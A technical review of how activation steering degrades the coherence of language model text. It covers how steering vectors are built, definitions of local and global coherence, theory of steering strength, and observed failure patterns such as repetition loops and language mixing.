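# Measuring how activation steering damages the coherence of language model text

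## Activation steering and what makes a text coherent

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. It usually adds one fixed vector to those activations at every step of generation. The model's trained weights and the user's prompt stay the same. Researchers use steering to make a model refuse unsafe requests, flatter its users less or take on a persona. The method takes little compute, but it has a well-known side effect. If the vector is too large or its direction is poorly chosen, the text repeats itself, contradicts itself or drifts away from the question.

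Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, observe that earlier work mostly recorded this damage as a change in a single number, either perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model) or an overall coherence score. Such a number shows that a text got worse, but not how. Explaining how requires knowing what steering does inside the model and what "coherent" means.

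### How steering enters the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program running it picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A three-sentence answer takes perhaps sixty rounds. The procedure has no separate step for planning a paragraph, so any coherence in the finished text must come from these single choices, each of which depends on the ones before it.

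The models in question are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. Every token has a running vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, that travels up through the stack, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

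h′ = h + attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Each layer's input includes what earlier layers added to the stream, so changing the stream at a middle layer affects every layer after it.

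Steering makes such a change, and it needs a direction to push in. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate the common recipe with the concept "code safety". They run the model on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, record the residual stream at one chosen layer, and average the recordings within each set. If μ₊ is the average over the safe prompts and μ₋ the average over the malicious ones, the steering vector is the difference of the two means:

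v = μ₊ − μ₋

The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common, such as the language or the general subject, and leaves their differences, which may include some the researcher didn't intend. If the safe prompts also happen to be shorter and more formal, the vector will partly represent shortness and formality as well as safety.

Two vectors both called "sycophancy" can differ because studies compute them differently. Izawa and colleagues follow a pipeline called Persona Vectors, which asks the model twenty questions under five pairs of opposing instructions, one calling for the trait and the other suppressing it, and averages the activations over all response tokens. Adarsh and colleagues take two-option questions, append each option in turn, and record the activations at the last token only.

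During generation, the program adds a multiple of the vector to the stream at the chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the concept, a negative α pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model unsteered. A toy example uses vectors of two numbers instead of thousands. If μ₊ is (3, 1) and μ₋ is (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). When α is 1, a token's stream moves from (0, 4) to (2, 3). When α is 10, it moves to (20, −6), which is far from every other vector in the example, but the later layers still have to process it.

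The size of the change to the model's activations depends on the length of v as well as on α. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales every vector to length one, so that α alone sets the size. Many studies skip this step. Models also stay coherent at different strengths, which is why Adarsh and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B at strengths up to 2, Gemma-2-9B up to 3 and Qwen3-8B up to 4. A finding that text is coherent up to α = 3 therefore applies only to the vector and model tested.

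Most of the experiments below steer the model at every generated token. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this lets the intervention influence predictions throughout a response, and that the effect of the same fixed vector depends on the state it is applied to. Steering also creates a feedback loop, because an odd word it causes at one step becomes part of the input at the next, so the model has to continue from its own damaged text while still being steered.

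Steering usually targets the residual stream, but not always. Izawa and colleagues steer only three attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, because they think steering the whole stream amplifies a lot of unrelated information. Another technique uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations into many separate features, and sets one feature to a chosen value.

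### Coherence, and four things it is not

Linguists call a structured group of sentences, such as a news article, a conversation or a chatbot's answer, a discourse. *Discourse Coherence*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), uses "coherence" for the relationship between sentences that makes a discourse different from a random assemblage of them. Its first example comes from Hobbs: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Each sentence makes sense alone, but a reader cannot see why one follows the other, and may start inventing reasons, such as a spinach shortage in France. Replacing the second sentence with one about a conference John had to attend fixes the problem, because it gives a reason for the journey. A text is coherent when its parts connect into something a reader can follow as one discourse. The reader infers much of that connection, so the text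 does not have to state it.

Local coherence is the connection between neighbouring sentences. Jurafsky and Martin trace it to relations such as reason or contrast, a steady focus on the same people and things, and a shared topic. A text can have some of these without the others. Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, discuss a short text in which a strike keeps John from getting to the airport. If the name in the last sentence is changed to Maria, the relation of cause and result may still hold, but the reader loses track of who the story is about.

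Global coherence is the organisation of the whole text around a topic, purpose or plan, such as an essay's claim and supporting premises or a story's plot. *CoUDA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes the same division from an older theory by Grosz and Sidner, in which global coherence concerns how the segments of a discourse fit together and local coherence concerns how attention moves from one item to the next. It damages the global coherence of a good text by shuffling the sentences, and the local coherence by replacing one sentence with a machine-written one that fits badly. Shuffling also damages local coherence, since it puts sentences that fit badly next to each other. A text can lack global coherence while every neighbouring pair of sentences is acceptable, but such a text usually has to be constructed deliberately.

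Fluency describes whether individual sentences are grammatical and natural. The spinach example is fluent. Language models write fluently, which is partly why their other failures are easy to miss. Even without steering, models with impressive surface fluency often struggle with global consistency and logical flow, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Which course?*, an account of a university course on discourse and text generation.

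Cohesion is the set of visible ties between sentences, such as pronouns, repeated words, and connectives like "because" and "however". It helps a reader, but it doesn't guarantee coherence and isn't strictly necessary for it. The "He" in "He likes spinach" refers back to John, but that doesn't make the text coherent. Jurafsky and Martin also give a seven-sentence passage about John, Jenny and a piano. The word "piano" appears in four of the sentences, but the passage is still incoherent because the focus jumps from John to Jenny to the shop to the living room and back. They also report that only 47% of discourse relations in English have an explicit connective, so readers have to infer the rest. Two neighbouring sentences in Liu and Strube's strike story have no person or thing in common, but readers connect them easily because the second gives an instance of what the first describes.

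Relevance is a relation between a text and its prompt, so a text can be entirely coherent and still answer a different question. Zhu and colleagues treat coherence as an intrinsic quality of a discourse and therefore score the text alone. Steering researchers are less consistent. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) scores relevance separately but includes fluency in its coherence score. Two papers that report "coherence" may therefore be measuring different things.

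Coherence is also distinct from factual truth, since a text can argue coherently that the earth is flat, and a list of true sentences on unrelated subjects is incoherent. Still, steering tends to reduce coherence and accuracy together. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared coherence scores with the accuracy of answers from steered Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and found correlations of 0.302 and 0.307. Answers with coherence scores near 1 were right 30–35% of the time, and those with a score of 5 were right 70–90% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that steering disrupts the computation behind the answers as well as their wording. That may be right, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation between answers, so neither coherence nor accuracy is a good substitute for measuring the other.

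### Five test texts

The texts in the table test the definitions on difficult cases. They were written for this purpose, not generated by a model. Each is a possible answer to the prompt "How do I stop my bicycle chain from rusting?"

| Type (constructed) | Text | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but disconnected | Wipe the chain dry after every wet ride. The library on Mill Street closes early on Fridays. Most violins have four strings. | Local coherence, and global coherence with it |
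| Locally linked but drifting | Wipe the chain with a rag after every wet ride. The best rags come from old cotton shirts. Cotton shirts became cheap once mills could spin the thread by machine. | Global coherence |
| Coherent but off the prompt | Bread dough rises because yeast gives off gas. Yeast works faster in the warm, so a loaf rises quickly in a heated kitchen. If your kitchen is cold, leave the dough overnight. | Relevance |
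| Repetitive | Keep the chain dry and oil it often. It is important to oil the chain often and to keep it dry. Oiling the chain often and keeping it dry is important. | Global coherence: there is a topic but no progress |
| Self-contradictory | Never oil a bicycle chain. Rust starts when water reaches bare steel. A coat of oil keeps the water off, so oil the chain every week. | Global coherence: no single plan can hold both pieces of advice |

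All five are fluent, so a check on single sentences would pass every one of them.

The drifting text is the contrived case mentioned above. Each sentence picks up something from the one before (rags, then shirts), so a reader who saw only two sentences at a time would find nothing wrong, but the text as a whole has no point. It also stops answering the question after its first sentence. In practice, loss of the plan and loss of relevance will often occur together, but they need separate names because the bread text loses only relevance. Nothing in it is wrong, and a reader without the prompt could not tell that it had failed.

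Repetition is harder to place. The neighbouring sentences share every noun, and one standard catalogue of discourse relations even lists restatement as a relation, so by the letter of the definition local coherence survives. What fails is the idea that a text is going somewhere. If global coherence meant only "stays on one topic", the repetitive text would earn full marks. That is the reason to define it by purpose or plan as well as topic. (A model stuck on one word is a different matter, since there fluency has gone too.)

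In the self-contradictory text, the first two sentences are compatible as long as the reader expects a reason to follow, and the last two form a good explanation. Only the first and last sentences contradict each other. If they were adjacent, the failure would also be local. Unlike a factual error, a contradiction can be detected from the text alone, even by a reader who knows nothing about bicycles and can't tell which of the two statements is false.

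### Intended change and damage

Steering is supposed to change the text. If a researcher steers a model towards apathy, its answers may become short, flat and barely organised, which is worse writing by most measures but may be exactly what the researcher wanted. Researchers who count every loss of quality as damage will therefore include effects they intended, but if they attribute every loss to the persona, they will never find any damage.

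Some steered text is plainly incoherent. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) prints an output, from one of its strongest settings, that consists of little more than "it", "just", "all" and "right" repeated over and over. The output's coherence score had fallen by 90 points and its trait score by almost 10. Since the trait did not appear, the damage can't be mistaken for the intended change.

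A low coherence score can reflect both the intended emotion and damage from steering. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters gave text steered towards joy an average coherence of 8.45 on a scale up to 10, and text steered towards anger 2.43. The angry text had collapsed into profanity. Anger explains some of the low score, but people can write furious letters in well-ordered paragraphs, so it cannot explain all of it. We can't tell from the ratings alone how much is due to anger.

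The obvious first control is an unsteered baseline, the same model's answer to the same prompt with no vector added. Adarsh and colleagues pair every steered answer with its baseline. They have the model always pick the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain any difference within a pair. They also steer towards a wide range of behaviours, from wealth-seeking to conscientiousness to average utilitarianism. If the same unwanted change appears across such different behaviours, it is unlikely to be part of what any one of them means.

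The baseline is necessary because unsteered text has faults of its own. Comparing steered text with it shows that something changed, but not whether the change is part of the trait. The best available control for that is to prompt the same model to show the same trait, without intervening on its activations. If the prompted apathetic answer is well organised and the steered one is a jumble, the disorder isn't caused by apathy.

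Written as a sum, with C for the coherence score of the unsteered, prompted and steered text:

C(unsteered) − C(steered) = [C(unsteered) − C(prompted)] + [C(prompted) − C(steered)]

The first bracket estimates how much coherence the text loses from expressing the trait, and the second estimates how much more it loses from steering. This split is fair only if the prompted and steered texts express the trait about equally strongly.

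*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports figures that allow this calculation. One of its tests uses steering in place of a written format instruction, such as a request to divide the answer into sections. A judge model (a language model prompted to grade another model's text) scored coherence out of 100. Gemma-2-9B scored 96.6 with neither instruction nor steering, 94.8 with the instruction in the prompt, and 82.3 with one of the paper's learned steering methods. Of the 14.3 points lost with steering, the request accounts for 1.8 and the method for 12.5. The steered model also followed the format less often than the prompted one (71.9% against 85.7%).

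The same method gives the opposite result on the small model Phi-3-mini. Steering lowered coherence from 92.4 to 85.4, but the written instruction lowered it to 84.6 with a similar success rate (72.5%, against 69.0% for steering). Practically all of the loss therefore came with the request itself, and someone who had only the unsteered baseline would have wrongly attributed it to steering.

Heyman and Vandeputte compare how strongly different methods express personality traits when coherence is held at the level that prompting reaches. Averaged over evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, the ordinary difference-of-means vector, applied at a single layer, scored 28.9 out of 100 for trait expression on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 91.5 for prompting. The scores were 30.2 and 95.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 34.8 and 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. These large gaps count against the idea that a strong persona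 naturally makes text incoherent, since prompting expressed the traits much more strongly at the same level of coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte's best steering methods, which intervene at every layer, matched or beat prompting on the same test, so the gap is not inherent to steering either.

The standard update probably damages coherence in part because it adds the same αv at every token. They found that prompting shifts the activations strongly at some tokens, for instance at sentence boundaries, and hardly at all at others. When they let the steering strength vary from token to token and kept the layer and training objective the same, the trait score at a coherence equal to prompting's rose from 57.4 to 66.8 on the smallest model and from 50.1 to 74.7 on Llama-3.1-8B.

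Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting across fifty behaviours. Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, while mean relevance was 44.0 under steering and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The direction of the difference agrees with Heyman and Vandeputte's results, but its size is somewhat suspect. The averages cover all trials, apparently including strengths at which the text was already incoherent. One of the prompted models was also GPT-4, a much stronger system than the steered Llama, so only the prompted Llama is a proper control.

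A second steering method can also serve as a control. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a trait could show while mean coherence stayed at 75 out of 100 or above. With an ordinary steering vector, Qwen3-8B reached 98.7 on hallucinating but only 3.3 on evil. With the paper's own method, a trained controller that adapts the push to the current activations, it reached 71.5 on evil above the same floor. Evil text can therefore be coherent, but the plain vector could not bring the trait out strongly without pushing mean coherence below 75. Although hallucinating sounds like a malfunction, the plain vector brought it out almost in full within the same limit.

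All of this works least well for confusion. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a grading prompt that instructs the judge to ignore whether an answer is correct but to reserve the top score for answers with no "signs of confusion", so a model successfully steered towards a confused persona loses points for showing the intended trait. A model prompted to act confused would lose points too, so the steered text should be compared with that model's score and not with 100. The comparison still depends on how confused the prompted model is. If the prompt produces mild confusion and the vector produces severe confusion, the scores cannot show whether the vector strengthened the trait or broke the model, and somebody has to read the texts.

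## What theory predicts as steering gets stronger

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified language model that as α grows, the probability of a typical word rises, peaks and then falls, and a few words end up with nearly all the probability. Doubling α therefore won't necessarily make a joyful answer twice as joyful. They then looked for the same pattern in eleven real models.

### A model simple enough to solve

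The simplified model stores one vector h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one, which gives the next-token probabilities. Training can set each context's vector freely. The model leaves out the layers that would produce these vectors, on the assumption that a large transformer is flexible enough to produce almost any vector.

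The proofs rest on two assumptions. The first is that the model is perfectly trained, meaning its probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. The second is that the vocabulary divides into disjoint sets of tokens, one per concept. Each context contains tokens from a single concept, and a token is more likely after contexts of its own concept than after others. In the paper's example, the three concepts are lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. Taimeskhanov and colleagues concede that the second assumption is unrealistic, since real contexts mix concepts and few abstract concepts correspond to a fixed list of words.

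The steering vector is the usual difference of means. Its effect on a token z depends on a single number, which the paper calls the log-odds:

M(z) = [average of log p(z) over contexts with the concept] − [average of log p(z) over contexts without it]

An M of 2 means the token is typically e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely after text about the concept as after other text. Under the first assumption, M is positive for every token that belongs to the target concept and zero or negative for all other tokens.

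The step from vector to scores is linear, so adding αv to h adds α times a fixed amount to each token's score. With perfect training, that amount is M(z) plus a constant that all tokens share, and the softmax cancels the constant. Steering therefore replaces log p(z) with log p(z) + αM(z), and the steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This formula doesn't depend on the disjoint sets. They matter only for the claims about whole concepts.

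### Why most words rise and then fall

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards joy as it continues "Tonight I feel", and only three words can come next. In this invented example, their unsteered probabilities are 0.1 for "ecstatic", 0.3 for "happy" and 0.6 for "tired", and their log-odds M(z) are 2, 1 and −1. At α = 1, the products p(z)·exp(αM(z)) are 0.74, 0.82 and 0.22. Dividing each by their sum gives the third row of the table.

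| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "tired" (M = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Steering towards joy at first makes the word "happy" more likely. Its probability peaks at about 0.47 when α is 0.83, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of the current distribution. That average increases with α, because probability moves to tokens with high M, so it passes the M of one token after another. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest fall throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token outside the target concept peaks at a smaller α than any token inside it. This suggests a useful middle range of α, in which the concept's words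 are becoming more likely while probability is still spread over many of them.

The concept as a whole behaves more simply. Its total probability rises along an S-shaped curve and never turns down. In the example, "ecstatic" and "happy" together go from 0.40 to 0.88 at α = 1 and to almost 1 at α = 3. A measure of how much joy the text contains would therefore keep improving while the choice of joyful words narrows to one. Most other concepts lose all their probability in the end. (The paper's prose describes some of them as returning to their unsteered level, but its own formula gives a limit of zero.)

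Real models follow the formula at moderate strengths, at least when the choice is between two words. The formula implies that the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities changes linearly with α. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built a model that assumes the same linear relationship. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make statements typical of, for example, a psychopath, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Their model's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. They restricted the analysis to strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others, because the regular pattern broke down at larger strengths.

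### The cost grows with the square of the strength

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering raises it by

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M(z) under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. In the joy example V is 1.29, so cross-entropy rises by about 0.007 at α = 0.1 and by 0.027, roughly four times as much, at α = 0.2. The formula has no term in plain α because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, and near the bottom of a smooth curve the first small steps cost almost nothing.

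The paper concludes from this that steering necessarily degrades performance. That is true only if the model was trained perfectly, since a small push in the right direction could improve a model that still has faults. Some of the increase in cross-entropy is also not damage, because a model that has become joyful as intended will predict ordinary web pages less well. The cross-entropy here measures how well the steered model predicts text written by others, whereas studies that report perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, usually compute it on text that the steered model wrote.

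*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derived a quadratic loss of performance two years before Taimeskhanov and colleagues published what they believe is the first theoretical account of how performance varies with steering strength. It studied the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behaviour, and assumed that the vector acts on the competing answers like random noise. Under that assumption, the upper limit on this probability falls with the square of the vector's length, while the guaranteed amount of the desired behaviour rises roughly in proportion to the length. Halving the length of a small vector would then halve its effect but reduce the damage to a quarter. The two derivations have very little in common, so the initial quadratic loss is probably not an artefact of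 either set of assumptions.

### Very strong steering makes the prompt irrelevant

In the simplified model cross-entropy would grow without end, because nothing limits the scores. Real transformers contain normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a standard length before the next component uses it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the output scores of a steered transformer as

y(α) = LN(h + αv + R(α)) Wᵀ

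where LN is the final normalisation, h is the unsteered residual stream at the steered layer, and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input, so R(α) stays below a fixed bound however large α becomes. The term αv has no such bound and eventually swamps the other two. Normalisation then removes its length and leaves only its direction:

y(α) → LN(v) Wᵀ as α → ∞

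This limit does not depend on the prompt. In the toy example from the previous section, two contexts have streams (0, 4) and (3, 1), and the steering vector is (2, −1). At α = 1 the steered streams are (2, 3) and (5, 0), which point in quite different directions. At α = 100 they are (200, −96) and (203, −99). Rescaled to length one, these become (0.90, −0.43) and (0.90, −0.44), so the later part of the network receives nearly the same input for both prompts.

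Once the output stops depending on the prompt, making α larger changes nothing, so cross-entropy should level off. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for a decline that flattens out. It supposes that activations normally stay within a limited region that the model learned to handle in training, and that strong steering pushes them out of it. The paper reports "utility", its term for coherent and relevant answering, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell on both sides and then flattened, and the fitted curves typically explained over 97% of the variation. The curves have several adjustable constants on each side of zero, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. They also track the combined probability of two prepared answers, so they do not directly show how coherent the model's own text is at each strength.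 A judge model did grade generated text for fluency, but in a separate comparison of steering methods. The two explanations are compatible, but in the simplified model the probabilities of most words rise and fall without any activation leaving a familiar region.

### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their results on models ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered towards twelve concepts, such as evil, joy, lying, mathematics and sycophancy. They took the eight most probable tokens at α = 200 and traced each one's probability back to α = 0. As α increased, most of these probabilities peaked and then declined, while a few rose throughout. When they steered a middle or late layer, many of the top tokens fitted the concept, such as "horrifying" and "destruction" for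 evil, or "okay", "yeah" and "whatnot" for apathy. When they steered an early layer, the top tokens were less related to the concept.

A strength of 200 cannot be compared with the values of 2 to 4 in the previous section because the vectors differ. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by expressing steering strength as a fraction of the current activation's length, and tests fractions from 0 to 1.

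The cross-entropy results were the clearest. On a million tokens of web text, every model showed a U-shape around zero and a plateau at large strengths. An earlier experimental study, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024), had reported growth with α² but did not make clear how far it extends. The new measurements confirm that it holds only near zero. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell as the researchers steered more strongly towards evil.

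The prediction of an S-curve for whole concepts held up less well. The paper's appendix calls it partially verified, "more often true than false". Curves for lying were rougher than those for joy, and curves for early layers were erratic. In some cases punctuation marks became the most probable tokens, and the output degenerated without expressing the concept. In others the curve rose, dipped and rose again, because the judge model had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter grading prompt removed most of the first rise.

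The judge's original instructions also limit what these curves can show about coherence. The judge had to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a model that wrote only "terror terror terror" would get the top score for evil.

### From word probabilities to broken text

The theorems concern one token at a time, so their consequences for a whole answer have to be inferred. Repetition is the easiest to derive. M(z) is the same whatever the preceding words are, so steering favours the same few tokens at every step. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) studies a model in which each word depends only on the one before. It calls a word "high inflow" if many other words lead to it with high probability, and proves that such words raise the upper limit on how often the text repeats. Steering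 turns the concept's strongest words into high-inflow words.

Once text starts to repeat, further repetition tends to become more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a single earlier occurrence of a sentence made the model more likely to write it again in over 90% of cases. Top-p sampling, which many programs use, can then prevent the model from leaving the loop. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves that a token whose probability reaches the threshold by itself becomes the only candidate. In the joy example, this happens to "ecstatic" at about α = 3.3. If every token in a loop passes the threshold by itself and stays above it, the model can never leave.

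These three studies examined unsteered models, and researchers still disagree about why those repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) reports that some blame repetition in the training text and others blame copying circuits in the trained network. Steering adds another cause, whichever explanation is right. However, as steering gets stronger, a real transformer's next-token probabilities approach a fixed distribution, which may be spread over several tokens. At that limit, a program that always picks the most probable token would repeat it forever, while one that samples would produce a jumble of the words the vector makes most likely.

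Relevance to the prompt disappears for a related reason. The prompt affects the formula only through p(z), which steering multiplies by a factor that is the same for every prompt. "Tired" starts out six times as likely as "ecstatic". Steering multiplies the odds in favour of "ecstatic" by 20 at α = 1 and by about 8,100 at α = 3, so at α = 3 "tired" stays ahead only if the prompt favours it by more than 8,100 to 1. Local coherence disappears too, because the context includes what the model has already written. At the limit, a new sentence can neither answer the question nor follow from the previous sentence.

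The theory predicts much less about moderate strengths, where text is damaged but still readable. It treats concepts as sets of words, so it does not capture how sentences relate to each other. The self-contradictory bicycle text in the previous section uses the same vocabulary as good advice, and putting the sentences of a sound answer in the wrong order changes none of its words. The theorems also hold the context fixed while α varies, so they leave out the feedback loop described in the previous section.

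The same gap affects the paper's practical advice. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest discarding strengths at which the output has visibly collapsed, then choosing the remaining strength that best brings out the concept while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit. Because cross-entropy is an average over single tokens of existing text, a strength could meet that limit and still produce answers that contradict themselves.

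## Recurring patterns of breakdown in steered text

In theory, very strong steering concentrates nearly all the probability on a few words. Published examples of failed outputs show a wider range of damage. Some repeat themselves, some change the subject or the language, and some take the requested change too far. Most of these examples are between one sentence and about a hundred tokens long, so they show failures that appear quickly rather than slow drift over a long answer.

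### What the broken texts look like

Looping on the target concept is the easiest pattern to recognise. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered the small model SmolLM3-3B towards "carrot", and it repeated the grammatical sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. A loop can also be a single word. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) quotes "contentment contentment" from a model steered towards an emotion.

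Repetition loops can pass automatic checks. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B to follow the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) when the user's message contradicted it. In one setting, 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops, yet the checker counted 27.6% of outputs as following the system prompt. The checkers look for surface features, such as the opening word or verb tense, which a loop can have by accident. The researchers therefore based their main results only on outputs that passed a separate quality rule.

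Other texts are about the concept instead of what the prompt asked for. In an example from Macocco and colleagues, the answer to "Narrate a conflict" begins "This sport is often played in pairs", then explains that you need to be able to skate. Macocco and colleagues don't say which method produced this answer, so it may come from fine-tuning (further training on texts about skating) rather than steering.

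Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, because their vectors represented verb tenses and should not have affected subject matter. Given three differently worded requests for any sentence at all, the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B wrote about a sunset, the sun in the sky and a new company policy. When steered towards the present tense, it began all three answers with "I am a 25-year-old", so the vector evidently encoded more than tense.

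Klerings and colleagues report a 94% success rate for tense on this task, but their main measures did not detect this change of subject. They therefore also compared steered and unsteered sentences with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure similarity in meaning. The average score was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 when the model had to repeat a given sentence, and 0.77 when it had to put a given sentence into another tense or aspect. Steered text seems to drift less when the task dictates the content.

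Steering can mix another language into the answer. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used steering to switch models between English, Chinese and Spanish, and incomplete switches produced mixtures such as "La statement you provided contains a factual inaccuracy". In Jeong's work on emotion vectors, the mixing was unintended. Under stronger steering, Qwen2.5-1.5B inserted the Chinese for "searched" into desperate text and "invade" into hostile text. Jeong takes this as a sign that emotion vectors encode the experience of an emotion and not its name. A few words are weak evidence for this, and "searched" is only loosely related to desperation. The vector may simply have raised the scores of some Chinese tokens along with English ones, since the model's vocabulary contains both.

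Over-steered text sometimes contains no words at all. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered models towards using emojis and asked "What is machine learning?" A successful answer was a definition with a few emojis, while an over-steered one was an unbroken row of emojis. Over-steering can also produce runs of punctuation, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that punctuation marks sometimes became the most probable tokens.

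Steering could leave an answer empty by changing only its first token. A model ends its text with a special end marker, so the answer would contain no words if steering made that marker the most probable first token. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report a milder case, in which steering was meant only to make an explanation of photosynthesis start with "Hello". The steered answer instead opened with "I can't engage in conversation" and was a few sentences long, compared with about 400 words without steering.

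Steering can also push text away from an unwanted feature and past the intended one. In another of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, the system prompt required the present tense, but the user demanded the past tense and asked how to save money. The steered model switched to the future tense: "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save ...". It then listed other things the reader would be unable to do. The checker passed this answer because it counted past-tense verbs and treated their absence as present tense.

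Klerings and colleagues report a smaller distortion. They steered a model towards the past tense while it was supposed to repeat "He has thought about this." Instead, it wrote "He had not thought about anything else." The verb moved into the past, but the meaning of the sentence also changed.

These patterns damage text in different ways. Loops stop a text from progressing and often make it less fluent, while leaked words damage single sentences. The sentences about 25-year-olds are fluent and coherent, and the answer about money keeps to one gloomy line of thought but fails as advice. A simple filter will therefore catch only some of the damage. Klerings and colleagues flagged an output as degenerate if it had no verb, repeated itself heavily or used too few different word sequences. The skating text would probably pass that test.

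### Controlled change, repetition and incoherence

Jeong steered nine small models, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, towards emotions such as calm, hostility, happiness and desperation. The steering vector, added at every layer, was between 0.005 and 0.05 times as long as the residual stream's own vector. Jeong used a separate language model to measure the perplexity of the output, and sorted the models into three groups: controlled change ("surgical" in the paper), repetitive collapse, and incoherence with high perplexity ("explosive").

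| Model | Perplexity at strength 0.005 | Perplexity at strength 0.05 | Ratio | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 29.8 | 52.1 | 1.7 | Controlled |
| Gemma-2-2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 | Controlled |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 47.5 | 41.4 | 0.9 | Controlled |
| Gemma-3-1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | 0.6 | Repetitive |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | 0.3 | Repetitive |
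| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 14.9 | 1869.8 | 125 | Incoherent |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 28.7 | 1252.9 | 44 | Incoherent |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | 12 | Incoherent |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 40.8 | 958.8 | 24 | Incoherent |

Steered text can fail in two opposite ways, by becoming too predictable or too surprising. The incoherent group's numbers are clearly distinct, but those of the repetitive and controlled groups overlap. The base version of Gemma-2-2B has the lowest ratio in the table, lower than those of both repetitive models, yet Jeong classifies it as controlled. Either Jeong based that classification on reading the texts, or the model belongs in the repetitive group.

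Jeong attributes repetitive collapse to the limited capacity of models with a billion parameters. GPT-2 has about an eighth as many and stayed controlled, so size alone can't be the reason. The groups match model families much better than model size, since the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model always fall in the same group. However, all nine models received the same maximum strength, and a model that looks controlled at 0.05 might collapse at 0.1. The groups may partly reflect how far each model had progressed through the same stages of breakdown.

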